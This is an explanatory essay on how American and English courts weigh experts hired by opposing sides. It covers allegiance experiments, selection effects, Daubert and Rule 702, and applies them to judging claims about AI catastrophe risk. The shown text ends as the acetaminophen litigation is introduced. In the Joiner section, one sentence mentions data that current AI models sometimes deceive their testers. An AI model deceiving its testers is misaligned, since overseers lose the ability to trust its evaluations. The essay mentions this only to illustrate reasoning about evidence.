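# How courts weigh partisan expert witnesses, and what that offers for judging testimony on AI risk

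## How does a court hear experts hired by opposing sides?

An expert witness is someone a court allows to give opinions, not just report observed facts, because of special knowledge. In countries whose law descends from England's, including the United States, each side in a lawsuit usually finds and pays its own experts. In a malpractice suit, for example, a surgeon hired by the patient may testify that an operation was careless, while one hired by the hospital explains why it was not. A judge or jury with no medical training then has to decide. Golan, in *The history of scientific expert testimony in the English courtroom*, traces clashes between scientific witnesses back at least two centuries, and argument over what to do about them back at least 150 years.

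Philosophers call the listener's difficulty the novice-expert problem, and most later writers start from the version in Goldman (2001), *Experts*. A novice hears two apparent experts contradict each other. He has no opinions on the subject, or none he trusts enough to use, and he cannot become an expert before he has to decide. Goldman asks whether the novice can still have good reason to believe one expert over the other. He compares the novice with a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime. The juror did not see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and how good each one's eyesight is. For experts, Goldman looks for similar outside evidence: how well each answers the other's objections, how many other experts agree, what those who assess experts think of them, what interests and biases each has, and how often each has been right before. Levy (2024),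 in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts these as sensible signs but doubts that a novice can read them properly without some of the expertise he lacks. For instance, a practised debater may seem more convincing than the person who knows the subject.

Nearly everyone is a novice when judging claims that AI will, or will not, cause mass death, loss of human control or extinction. The event has not happened, so nobody can check the claims against evidence from it. Many of the people who know the systems best build them for a living. An executive may own shares that would lose value under a strict safety law. A researcher who has spent years issuing a warning, or dismissing one, has a reputation to lose, and a campaigner has a cause and donors. Such interests exist on both sides and don't prove anyone wrong, but they leave a legislator or a newspaper reader in roughly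 the position of a jury when two paid experts disagree.

### Who decides what

The two sides in a case are called the parties. In a civil case, they are the plaintiff, who sues, and the defendant, who is sued. Their lawyers choose the witnesses and ask most of the questions. The judge rules on the law and on the admissibility of evidence, meaning whether the jury may hear it at all. The jurors, who are ordinary citizens, decide the facts and the weight of the evidence, meaning how much it counts. In a trial without a jury, the judge decides these too.

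One side also carries the burden of proof. In an ordinary civil case the plaintiff must persuade the jury that the claim is more likely true than not, and in a criminal case the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If jurors in a civil case find the two experts equally convincing, they do not have to work out which is right, because the plaintiff has not met the burden and the defendant wins. Public argument about AI has no agreed rule of this kind, and people who disagree about the danger also tend to disagree about who has to prove what.

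Ordinary witnesses may testify only to facts they perceived themselves. Keegan (2024), in *Evaluating the Expert Witness in the Modern Legal Landscape*, dates the modern exception for experts to *Folkes v Chadd*, an English case of 1782. Landowners in Norfolk had used an embankment to reclaim land from the sea, and their opponents blamed it for the decay of Wells Harbour. The engineer John Smeaton had not observed the harbour, and the trial judge refused to hear him because he could offer only opinion. Lord Mansfield disagreed on appeal, because Smeaton understood how harbours fail and was reasoning from undisputed facts about tides, winds and shifting sands. In a 1953 case about damage from blasting, the Scottish judge Lord Cooper stated the limit of the exception: experts give the judge or jury criteria for testing a conclusion, but the judge or jury still decides.

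The exception lets lawyers choose among witnesses. Saks (2023) points out in *Expert Evidence* that only so many people saw the accident, whereas experts can be plentiful. A lawyer who dislikes the first expert's view can look for a second, and then has ample opportunity to influence that expert's view of the case. American trial lawyers' slang for expert witnesses is "saxophones", because the lawyer plays the tune.

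### One expert, from hiring to verdict

Suppose a factory worker with kidney disease sues the maker of a solvent in US federal court. He has to prove that the solvent caused the disease, so his lawyer needs a toxicologist.

The lawyer talks to three experts. Two think the link is weak. The third thinks it is strong, and the lawyer hires her. The manufacturer will probably never learn what the other two thought. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, part of *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, ordinarily shields the opinions of experts whom a party consulted for the case but does not plan to call to testify. The other side can obtain those opinions only in narrow circumstances, such as when it has no practicable way to get opinions on the same subject elsewhere.

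The toxicologist is now a retained expert, chosen and paid by one side. Judge Grant (2023), writing for a federal appeals court, held that this label depends on when and why a witness became involved in the case, not on the subject of the testimony. The worker's kidney doctor, who was treating him before anyone thought of suing, can offer opinions as well as facts. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida calls such a doctor a "hybrid" witness and does not expect the long written report that a retained expert must produce.

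That report is the main instrument of disclosure. The toxicologist must prepare and sign it herself, and it must contain:

- all the opinions she will express, with the basis and reasons for them;
- the facts or data she considered in forming them;
- any exhibits she will use to summarise or support them;
- her qualifications, including everything she has published in the previous ten years;
- every case in the previous four years in which she testified as an expert, at trial or by deposition;
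- her pay for the study and the testimony.

The manufacturer's lawyers can use this to look for an old article that contradicts her new opinion, or to check whether she testifies only for plaintiffs. But Rule 26 protects drafts of the report and most messages between lawyer and expert. The exceptions are messages about pay, about facts or data the lawyer supplied and the expert considered, and about assumptions the lawyer supplied and the expert relied on. So the manufacturer can find out that the lawyer told the toxicologist to assume ten years of daily exposure, but ordinarily not that he talked her out of a cautious sentence in the second draft.

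Unless the judge sets other dates, the worker's side must hand over the report at least 90 days before trial. If the manufacturer wants an expert solely to rebut it, that expert's report is due within 30 days of the first. The manufacturer's lawyer may depose the toxicologist only after receiving her report. In the deposition, the lawyer questions her under oath, outside the courtroom, while someone records every word. The manufacturer normally has to pay a reasonable fee for her time. If she later changes her opinion, the worker's side must disclose the change before trial. By then both sides know fairly precisely what she will say, and if her testimony in court differs, the manufacturer's lawyer can read her earlier answer aloud.

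The manufacturer may now ask the judge to keep her from testifying. The judge applies the Daubert standard, a test of whether an expert's opinion is reliable enough for a jury to hear. If her opinion fails and the worker has no other expert on the cause of his disease, he will usually lose without a trial.

If she passes, she takes an oath at trial, and the worker's lawyer questions her about her training and her opinion. The manufacturer's lawyer then cross-examines her, looking for weak points and very likely mentioning her fee. Later the manufacturer calls its own toxicologist, who has prepared in the same way and thinks the dose was far too small to do harm. The judge may also appoint an expert whom neither side chose, but does not have to. Saks warns that when one side has readier access to a kind of expertise, the lack of an opposing expert can make the situation look better when it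 is actually worse, because without disagreement there seems to be nothing to disagree about.

Before jurors deliberate, the judge instructs them on the law and the burden of proof, and commonly tells them that they may accept all, part or none of what an expert said. This instruction gives them little help in choosing. The judge in a 2003 New York malpractice trial over a newborn girl's infection gave new jurors the same message at the start, telling them that "you must decide which of the witnesses you believe", according to the Hudson Institute, a think tank.

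The jurors deliberate in private and generally return a verdict without reasons, so neither toxicologist learns whether the jurors followed the chemistry, disliked an expert's fee, or gave up on the science and decided the case on the burden of proof.

### When an interest kept a witness out

For centuries a court would not have let the worker himself testify. Justice Brennan traced the history in the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Ferguson v. Georgia* (1961). By the end of the sixteenth century English courts barred the parties to a civil case from giving evidence, and in the seventeenth they extended the bar to anyone else with an interest in the outcome. Judges came to justify the bar by saying that such people might not be trustworthy. The American colonies adopted the rule. In 1762 a Pennsylvania court refused to swear in a defendant because the point at issue needed proof from "indifferent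 witnesses", meaning neutral ones. An expert whose fee was due whichever side won did not stand to gain or lose by the verdict, which is presumably why courts could hear engineers like Smeaton while the bar was still in force.

In the early nineteenth century the philosopher Jeremy Bentham led the attack in England on the rule that barred interested witnesses from testifying. He wanted rules that let the truth in, and the historian Macaulay argued in 1835 that courts should take all evidence for whatever it was worth. Parliament had by then made a small start with the *Civil Procedure Act, 1833*. Some witnesses counted as interested only because they could use the verdict later in a dispute of their own. The Act let them testify but removed their interest by preventing them from using a favourable verdict that way.

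Ten years later it dropped the bar for nearly everyone but the parties and their husbands or wives. The preamble to the *Evidence Act 1843* justified the change on the grounds that the exclusions often obstructed the search for truth, and that the people deciding a case should have full information and judge the credibility of witnesses for themselves. In 1851 Parliament let the parties to civil cases testify too, through *An Act to amend the Law of Evidence*. In the United States, Michigan began admitting interested witnesses who were not parties in 1846, and Connecticut began admitting parties in 1849. People accused of crimes had to wait longest. Maine became the first place in the English-speaking world to let them testify generally in 1864, and England did not do so until 1898. Georgia still did not allow it when Ferguson's case reached the Supreme Court.

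Brennan gives no count of wrong verdicts before and after courts let interested people testify, so the only evidence he offers on whether the change did harm is the opinions of people who watched it happen. Some of those opinions are useful because they contradicted what the people who held them had expected. James Stephen, an authority on English criminal law, wrote in 1863 that a system in which the accused gave evidence would almost enforce perjury. Twenty years later, after long experience as a criminal judge, he thought that the power to give evidence greatly helped innocent men.

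Since then, courts have usually dealt with a witness's interest by exposing it and letting the jury decide how much to discount the testimony. They treat an expert's fee the same way. The expert must disclose it, and the other side may use it to challenge the expert's credibility. Part of the old bar remains in American lawyers' ethics rules, which generally forbid paying an expert a fee that depends on who wins. British courts have gone somewhat further. Keegan describes a Supreme Court decision, *Kennedy v Cordia*, under which a judge considers an expert's impartiality before admitting the evidence, though the parties still choose their own experts.

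Discounting works tolerably well for an ordinary witness, because jurors can compare the story with their own experience, but it works less well for an expert such as a toxicologist. In 1843, the year Parliament lifted the bar, a British court remarked that experts are so biased towards their own side that "hardly any weight should be given to their evidence". Saks quotes this as an early example of a complaint that judges still make. But a jury that took the remark literally and disregarded both experts would have to decide a scientific question without scientific evidence. Knowing an expert's fee also doesn't help when the expert is sincere but the whole field is mistaken. For decades, arson investigators relied on nearly two dozen supposed signs of a deliberate fire, until testing showed that the signs did not distinguish deliberate fires from accidents.

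The best-known statement of the problem with opposing experts is *Historical and practical considerations regarding expert testimony* (1900, usually cited from the 1901 *Harvard Law Review*) by Learned Hand, later a celebrated federal judge. Hand noted that courts had once used expert knowledge in other ways. They had put people who knew the trade on the jury (in London, cooks and fishmongers tried those accused of selling bad food), or had called in skilled advisers whose opinion the court could adopt or reject. Hand thought the later method, calling experts as witnesses before a lay jury, was an anomaly. Each expert speaks from experience that the jurors lack. When two experts contradict each other, the jurors have to choose between them, yet it is "just because they are incompetent for such a task" that the court needed an expert. He concluded that only a tribunal of people with the specialised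 experience could validly test the rival claims. Lawyers sometimes reply that jurors can at least judge which expert is more credible, but Saks, writing more than 120 years after Hand, calls that "more of an illusion than a solution".

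## How much does being hired change what an expert says?

Courts let jurors discount an expert's testimony because of the fee, but how much they should discount it depends on how the hiring affected the testimony. The worker's toxicologist in the solvent case may be telling the jury what the client needs while privately believing something else. She may have started with an open mind and drifted towards the lawyer's view without noticing, which psychologists call adversarial allegiance. Or the lawyer may have hired her because she already believed what she now says in court. This last possibility, the selection effect, can produce two witnesses who disagree widely even though neither has changed their mind.

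*Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013), a post on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, divides partisan experts in much the same way, into the "hired gun", the unconscious team player and the outlier whose fringe view happens to suit a litigant. All three may give a jury the same testimony with the same confidence.

Trial records don't clearly separate the effect of being hired from lawyers' choice of experts. Some American states can confine a sex offender after his prison sentence ends if a court finds him too dangerous to release, and in these cases opposing psychologists often score the same man on the same tests. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) describes a 2008 study of 23 such trials in Texas. Prosecution experts' scores averaged about one standard deviation higher than defence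 experts' scores (*d* = 1.03), where the standard deviation measures how widely individual scores scatter. But the lawyers had chosen these experts, and *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) points out that such a gap could come from lawyers picking people who already leaned their way, and that only a true experiment can settle the matter.

### An experiment with a pretend client

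In an experiment reported in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review offenders' files and deceived them about who the client was. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers offered free training in two common risk tests to clinicians who would come back later and score files for an out-of-state "justice system". Of the 118 who signed up, 108 returned three weeks later and met a lawyer for 15 minutes. He told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. All of them scored the same three real cases, and some scored a fourth.

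The lawyer's pitch was mild. *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), a forensic psychologist's account reposted by the campaign group RSOL Wisconsin, gives some of the lawyer's lines. In the defence role, he said his team tried to help courts see that not every sex offender is a high risk. In the prosecution role, he said the offenders his unit brought to trial were more likely than others to reoffend. In both roles he hinted at more work if the job went well. Only four participants guessed the truth, and the researchers discarded the data from those four.

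One of the tests, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), is scored out of 40, and the scorer has to judge such things as whether a man is "glib" or "superficially charming". On each of the three main cases, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. Short gives the effect sizes as 0.55 to 0.85. At the top of that range, if scores follow a bell curve, the average prosecution expert gave a higher score than about 80% of the defence experts. The other test, the Static-99R, relies mostly on facts such as age and criminal record. Its effect sizes were only 0.14 to 0.42, and the difference was statistically significant in one case out of four.

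The most likely reason for the difference is that the PCL-R leaves more room for a scorer's sympathies to affect the result, since people can honestly disagree about a man's charm more easily than about how many convictions he has. This is only one comparison, between two tests that also differ in other ways, but a smaller experiment points to the same explanation. McAuliff and Arter (2016), whose study Short summarises, had 25 experts read a police interview with a child who was said to be a victim of abuse. The experts leaned towards the side they had been assigned (*d* = 0.84 for the share of their comments that favoured the prosecution), especially when the interview was not blatantly flawed.

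In the most quoted result from Murrie's experiment, the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as if they were opposing each other at trial, and the prosecution expert's PCL-R score was more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs. But that benchmark assumes that experts on the same side score fairly consistently, and these experts did not. For one offender, the prosecution experts' scores ran from about 12 to 35, and the defence experts' from about 17 to 34. A three-point difference between the sides, with effect sizes of 0.55 to 0.85, implies a standard deviation of about four or five points within each side. With that much variation, roughly one pair in six would show the same gap even without allegiance. So allegiance seems to have about doubled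 the number of large gaps, rather than increasing it tenfold as the 3% benchmark implies, and inconsistency between experts produced much of the rest.

Because experts were assigned to sides at random, the selection effect cannot explain the three points. The experiment is less informative about motive. Both sides paid the same, so the size of the fee can't be the reason, but an expert hoping for more work might have skewed a score on purpose. The researchers think the bias was mostly unconscious. When they asked participants who was most vulnerable to it, people in the public sector named private practitioners, and experienced experts named beginners. That fits unconscious bias, though someone who had skewed a score deliberately would be unlikely to admit it.

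The experiment probably understates allegiance in one respect. Its experts spent only fifteen minutes with a lawyer, while real experts may work with one for months. Real experts on opposing sides may also interview different people and gather different facts.

### What later tests found

An exact repeat would be difficult because the deception only worked if practising experts suspected nothing, and Boccaccini said, "We're pretty sure they'll never believe us again." Later researchers have mostly run cheaper studies in which people read a case and imagine that one side has hired them. The results are mixed.

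Short gave 82 participants the transcript of a police interrogation, either alone or with material from the prosecution or the defence, and asked how coercive the questioning was. Those assigned to a side tended to give answers that favoured it. In a second experiment, some participants also read about an expert's duty to the court, which made no detectable difference. But that experiment had only 38 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

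*The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) reports the newest test, set in Germany, where courts ask psychologists whether a witness's account is credible. The researchers gave 159 psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous allegation of child abuse and told each of them that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had retained them. The defence group rated the allegation least credible, at about 20 on a 100-point scale against about 27 for the group working for the alleged victim's lawyer, but the differences between the three groups fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = .060). When participants picked out the most important evidence, those working for the defence chose more points against the allegation, though this effect was small and only just significant (*p* = .047). Half the participants had to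 list the relevant evidence and check each piece against three rival explanations that the researchers supplied, but this did not measurably reduce the bias.

Otzipka and Volbert also review two earlier sets of experiments that used the same retention letters. The letters produced allegiance in the experiments by Sauerland and colleagues but not in those by Arbiyah and colleagues.

These weaker results don't overturn the 2013 experiment's finding. Only ten of the 159 participants in the German study were certified specialists in legal psychology, the reward was a voucher for five or seven euros, and nobody had reason to expect another job. German practice also requires the expert to rule out every other explanation before calling an account credible, which kept ratings low in all the groups. But the mixed results make it unwise to treat 0.85, or even 0.55, as a constant effect of being hired.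 The allegiance effect seems to be real, to vary a good deal with the task, and to leave many experts' opinions more or less unchanged.

### The same X-rays, read twice

Joseph Gitlin and colleagues at Johns Hopkins found a much larger gap in American lawsuits over asbestos, a mineral fibre that scars the lungs. The radiology news site AuntMinnie covered their study in *Study sounds alarm over integrity of expert readers' testimony*. Claimants' lawyers had sent chest X-rays to "B readers", doctors who have passed a federal examination in spotting dust disease. The B readers saw signs of asbestos-related change in nearly all the films, while independent radiologists saw them in less than 5% of the same films.

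The near-100% figure largely reflects how the researchers got the films, so it doesn't prove that the lawyers' readers sold their opinions, though some may have. The second AuntMinnie article, *Part I: The back story on asbestos x-ray B readers*, explains that the first readers had already called the 551 films positive. The study does not include the films they called negative, so it cannot give the rate at which they found disease.

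That matters because honest mistakes alone can produce a large gap between first and second readings. Suppose, as an extreme case, that none of the workers was ill and that every reader, honest and unpaid, wrongly calls 4% of healthy films positive. A lawyer who sent out about 13,800 films would get back 551 positives. If readers make their mistakes independently, a second reader would confirm only 4% of those. Real readers tend to misread the same faint marks, and some of the workers presumably were ill, so a second reader would probably confirm more than 4%, and honest error is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Without the missing films, though, nobody can say how much of it honest error explains.

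Otha Linton, a radiology consultant who took part, thought the difference was too large to be random error. He noted in PropertyCasualty360's *Asbestos Expert Testimony Doubted* (2004) that doctors reading X-rays ordinarily disagree about a third of the time. But he was comparing the difference with ordinary disagreement, rather than with disagreement over films that a lawyer had kept because one reader called them positive.

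The study itself had ties to the defence side. Linton said the money came from a group of lawyers, most of them on that side, and Gitlin had previously consulted for lawyers defending companies against asbestos claims. David Setter, an asbestos-defence lawyer, had helped start the project after noticing that claimants' lawyers kept going back to the same readers. Anyone who discounts the first set of readings because of its sponsor should at least ask about the sponsor of the second, though these ties don't make the second set wrong.

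Gitlin's comparison therefore shows that something went badly wrong between the X-ray and the lawsuit, but not which source of partisanship caused it. Readers may have lied or unconsciously favoured the side that hired them, or lawyers may have found the few doctors with an honest but very low threshold for calling a film abnormal. We can't tell which from the readers' federal certification, because the programme did not keep checking how they performed in their ordinary work, as Attfield and Petsonk (2004) noted in the journal that published the study.

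### Choosing from ten experts

The selection effect is easier to calculate than to observe. Suppose that experts' honest opinions on a question follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that each side consults ten randomly chosen experts and calls the one whose opinion helps it most. On average, the highest of ten opinions is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the lowest is 1.54 below. The two witnesses' opinions therefore differ by about 3.1 standard deviations on average, even though both say exactly what they believe.

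In the solvent case, suppose toxicologists' estimates of the chance that the solvent caused the worker's disease average 50%, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The jury would hear the worker's expert say about 65% and the manufacturer's expert say about 35%. Only about 6% of toxicologists would give a higher estimate than the worker's expert, and about 6% would give a lower one than the manufacturer's.

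| Experts each side consults | Average gap between the two witnesses (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 5.0 |

Even choosing the better of two experts produces a bigger gap than the largest one in Murrie's experiment. The table assumes that lawyers can rank experts perfectly and that consulting them costs nothing, and neither is true. But a lawyer may not need to consult ten experts to benefit from choosing among them. Robertson (2014), in *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution*, argues that lawyers can often predict an expert's opinion from publications, past cases and word of mouth. He cites a study of doctors who frequently testified about brain injuries at birth, in which only 21% came close to splitting their work evenly between plaintiffs and defendants.

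A lawyer who can't predict what an expert will conclude can still get a favorable report by trying several experts. Gelbach (2014), in *Expert Mining and Required Disclosure*, gives the example of a dispute over whether some soil is contaminated. If the soil is clean and each expert's test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding contamination, a plaintiff who hires 15 experts has a 54% chance of getting at least one report of contamination. If the soil is contaminated and each test has a 25% chance of missing it, a defendant who hires only five experts has a 76% chance of getting at least one report that finds none. Federal procedure, as described earlier, mostly hides the opinions of experts whom a party consulted but did not call.

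Letting each side choose its own expert does more damage when the field is lopsided. If 95 out of 100 toxicologists reject a theory, a court may still hear one for it and one against. Robertson objects that two opposing experts always over-represent the minority view. A juror who correctly concludes that both are sincere still doesn't know what the other 98 think. Robertson proposes having an intermediary pick the expert and conceal from the expert which side is asking.

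Experts do some of the selecting themselves, by deciding which side they will work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty which side they would work for in capital cases. Most (68%) would work for any of the defence, the prosecution or the court. But 9% would refuse only the prosecution, and this group was on average much more strongly opposed to the death penalty. Nobody would refuse only the defence. Neal measured what work people said they would accept, not what they wrote once hired, so her survey is evidence of selection but doesn't show whether allegiance adds to it.

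### Why the fee may not depend on the verdict

Lawyers' ethics rules deal mainly with the crudest of these problems, the bought opinion. An expert who is paid only if the client wins has much the same stake in the verdict as the parties, whom courts once barred from testifying. Such a contingent fee is improper under the common law of most American jurisdictions, according to the North Carolina State Bar's *2022 Formal Ethics Opinion 5* (2022). In a 1998 case quoted in The Indiana Lawyer's *DTCI*, the Tennessee Supreme Court explained that an expert with a share in the damages has "a powerful motive for exaggeration, suppression, and misrepresentation", most obviously when the expert is telling the jury how large the damages should be.

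Some litigants do give their experts a financial stake in the outcome. *Murray v. Just In Case Bus. Lighthouse, LLC* (Justia) describes a Colorado dispute in which a company hired a businessman to advise on its lawsuit, gave him a ten per cent interest in the outcome and then named him as an expert. The other side objected, and the trial judge limited his testimony but did not exclude him altogether. English law does not completely ban conditional fees for experts either. Civil Litigation Brief's *Can an expert work on a conditional fee basis* (2025) quotes official guidance that strongly discourages them, and a judge's statement that a court would consent to such a fee only in a very rare case.

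The ban doesn't remove the other incentives. A lawyer may still hint at future work, as the one in Murrie's experiment did, and an expert on a flat fee may still come to feel part of the team. The ban also doesn't affect selection, because a lawyer who has found an expert who sincerely agrees with their side has no need to offer a bonus.

### Experts who had already taken a side

Many people who testify or campaign about AI catastrophe published their views long before anyone offered to pay them to testify. For them, the selection effect is the most plausible of the three. If a computer scientist has argued for ten years that AI could wipe out humanity, or that the idea is fanciful, a fee paid this year did not cause the belief. But the belief may well explain why this scientist was chosen to testify over a colleague with a less quotable view. The same selection happens without a fee when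 a legislative committee invites one known pessimist and one known optimist.

If an expert has a public record, as a newly hired toxicologist may not, a listener can also compare the testimony with what the expert wrote before being hired. If the two match, the hiring probably changed little. If the expert has moved from a cautious "possible" to "likely" since being hired, without new evidence, allegiance or a bought opinion becomes a plausible explanation.

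The match would not show that the earlier view was disinterested, because people can grow attached to a position with no client involved. *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (2008) compared studies of three tests that predict whether offenders will commit further crimes, including the Static-99. The correlation between test scores and later crimes averaged .37 in studies by a test's own authors and .28 in studies by other researchers. Test authors may have used their tests more skilfully, but pride in their own work could produce the same gap.

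An expert can keep the same conclusion and still choose how to present it. According to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*, evaluators who worked for the defence were more inclined to report an offender's five-year risk and to stress the uncertainty, while those who worked for the prosecution preferred to report the ten-year risk. Both figures can be accurate. This was a survey, so it can't show whether evaluators picked up these habits by working for one side or chose the side that suited habits they already had. An expert on AI has the same choice, since the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 may be very different from the chance by 2100. The expert's earlier writings will often show which one they used before being hired.

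## What must an expert's opinion pass before a jury may hear it?

A lawyer who keeps looking can usually find an expert who sincerely agrees with the client, but American judges can keep some of those experts from testifying to the jury. When the solvent manufacturer asks the judge to exclude the worker's toxicologist, the judge rules on admissibility before any juror weighs the testimony. Judges have used two main tests over the past century. Under the older test, the judge finds out what other specialists think of the expert's method. Under the newer one, the judge must also examine the method itself.

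### From Frye to Kumho Tire

James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, wanted an expert to tell the jury that he had passed an early lie-detector test based on blood pressure. The trial judge refused, and in *Frye v. United States* (1923) the appeals court agreed. It held that a method must have gained general acceptance in its field, and that the lie detector had not yet gained it.

A judge can apply this test without understanding physiology, by identifying the right experts and finding out what they accept. But the choice of experts can decide the result, since people who run lie detectors for a living are more likely than physiologists to believe in them. A sound new method also fails the test until the rest of the field accepts it.

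Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, adopted in 1975, did not mention the Frye test's requirement of general acceptance. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the families of two boys born with limb defects blamed Bendectin, a drug their mothers had taken for morning sickness. The manufacturer pointed to more than 30 published studies, none of which had found that the drug caused birth defects. The families' experts relied on animal experiments, the drug's chemical structure and their own unpublished reanalyses of the human data. The lower courts excluded this testimony for lack of general acceptance. The Supreme Court held that Rule 702 had replaced the Frye test and sent the case back. From then on, federal judges had to decide for themselves whether an expert's reasoning was reliable, and the Court suggested some factors to consider.

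The judge first asks whether a test could show the expert's theory to be false, and whether anyone has run one. The toxicologist's claim that the solvent damages kidneys is testable, because researchers could compare exposed workers with similar unexposed ones and find no difference. They couldn't test a claim that the solvent harms only people with an undetectable sensitivity. The signs that arson investigators took as evidence of a deliberate fire were testable long before anyone tested them properly.

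Peer review and publication give other specialists a chance to find mistakes. The Court did not require publication, because good work may be too new or too specialised to have been published. The error rate matters most for techniques that give definite answers. If a laboratory test finds solvent in 5% of kidneys that contain none, the judge can take that into account. The error rate is much less clear for a toxicologist's overall judgment about the cause of a disease, or for a forecaster's judgment about an event that has never happened.

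The judge can also consider whether standards control how people use the technique. In the experiment by Murrie and colleagues, allegiance was stronger on the test that left more to the scorer's judgment, which is one reason such standards matter. General acceptance remains a factor, but no single factor is decisive.

When the Bendectin case came back, the appeals court excluded the families' experts again. It considered, among other things, whether an expert had formed an opinion through research independent of the lawsuit or in order to testify. This is close to comparing an expert's testimony with what the expert wrote before anyone hired them.

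In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician who had smoked blamed his lung cancer on PCBs, industrial chemicals he had been exposed to at work. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice injected with huge doses developed a different kind of tumour from his. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts' testimony. It held that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion", and need not accept a connection that rests only on the expert's word. The Court also told appeals courts to defer equally to trial judges' decisions to admit or exclude expert testimony.

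Claims about AI often have this kind of gap. An expert may have good data showing that current models sometimes deceive their testers, but that is far from showing that AI will wipe out humanity. There is a similar gap when an expert argues from the failings of current models that no future system could be dangerous.

*Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to experts whose knowledge comes from experience. A tyre on a minivan had burst, killing a passenger, and the plaintiffs' tyre analyst concluded that the tyre was defective, largely by looking at it and feeling it. The Court said judges could adapt the Daubert factors to the field, but an expert must bring to court "the same level of intellectual rigor" as specialists use in their ordinary work. It upheld the exclusion of the analyst's testimony.

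### What the 2023 amendment corrected

The federal rule-makers wrote these decisions into Rule 702 in 2000. An expert now had to have sufficient facts or data, use reliable methods, and apply them reliably to the case. Christen (2025) recounts in *Engilis v. Monsanto Company* that many judges still treated two of these requirements, sufficient facts and reliable application, as questions of weight for the jury. If the toxicologist had relied on studies of a different solvent, such a judge would have let her testify and left the manufacturer's lawyer to point out the problem.

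A further amendment to Rule 702 took effect on 1 December 2023. Ta, Burns and Azih (2025), in *How Amended Rule 702 Affects Testimony In Patent Litigation*, call it the most significant in 25 years. The side that offers the expert must now show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets every requirement. The last requirement used to be that the expert had applied the methods reliably. Now the opinion itself must reflect a reliable application, so an expert who did careful work can't claim more than the work supports.

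The judge has to find only that the opinion is probably reliable, not that it is probably right, so two toxicologists who contradict each other can both testify. The rule-makers also explained that the amendment does not require judges to "nitpick" an expert's opinion. In the District of New Hampshire's *Collision Communications, Inc. v. Nokia Solutions and Networks OY* (2023), a software expert wanted to testify about how much time a company's engineers had spent on a project, although the company's time logs were incomplete. The judge allowed the testimony because the expert had also checked the source code records and other evidence. In her view, an opinion with a weak factual basis is admissible, but one that rests on the expert's unsupported assertion is not. An expert also may not simply repeat what other people have said. In the Northern District of California's *Musk v. Altman* (2026),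 a judge applied that limit to borrowed estimates of the chance of human extinction.

The expert's opinion in *Engilis* failed. Peter Engilis had sprayed the weedkiller Roundup at his homes in Florida several times a month for 25 years, and he developed a blood cancer. His expert, an experienced cancer doctor named Andrew Schneider, listed the possible causes and ruled them out one by one until Roundup remained, which is a method courts accept. But Schneider ruled out obesity because a fact sheet, whose author nobody could identify, said that Engilis was "negative" for it.

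Monsanto's lawyer then showed Schneider medical records listing Engilis's body mass index as 32.9 in 2000 and 33 in 2014. Anything over 30 counts as obese. Schneider replied that the distribution of body fat mattered more, but he had never examined Engilis, spoken to him or seen a photograph of him, and he conceded that he couldn't say whether Engilis was obese. He then argued that obesity does not cause this cancer, citing his 34 years of practice and an article he had found on Google the night before. Neither argument was in his report.

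The trial judge excluded Schneider's opinion. Engilis had no other evidence that Roundup caused his cancer, so Monsanto won without a trial. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the decision in August 2025 and said there is no presumption in favour of admitting expert testimony. It did not decide whether Engilis was obese, or whether obesity causes the disease. Schneider went wrong by claiming he had ruled out obesity when he had no good reason to. As Christen noted, experts do not have to rule out every other possible cause, so Schneider might have done better to admit that he could not exclude obesity and explain why he still blamed Roundup.

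Lawyers who defend companies were pleased, and some were surprised. Faegre Drinker's *Clearing the Weeds* quotes the same trial judge's earlier description of the Ninth Circuit as "more tolerant of shaky expert opinions than other circuits". Not every court has adopted the new wording. Reed Smith's *Ninth Circuit Gets on Board with the Rule 702 Amendments* criticizes the Sixth Circuit for overlooking it in a case where the court still upheld an expert's exclusion. It is hard to tell from these cases how much difference the amendment makes, because the judges in both *Engilis* and *Collision* applied the old wording and said the new wording would have led to the same result.

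### Acetaminophen and autism

A trial judge and an appeals court applied Rule 702 to the same expert reports in a group of lawsuits over acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol (paracetamol in Britain). They reached opposite conclusions about the most important report. Parents claimed that taking the drug in pregnancy had caused autism or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in their children, and that manufacturers and shops should have warned them. The federal courts sent the cases to one judge in New York, Denise Cote. The two sides agreed to first address general causation, or whether the drug can cause these conditions at all.

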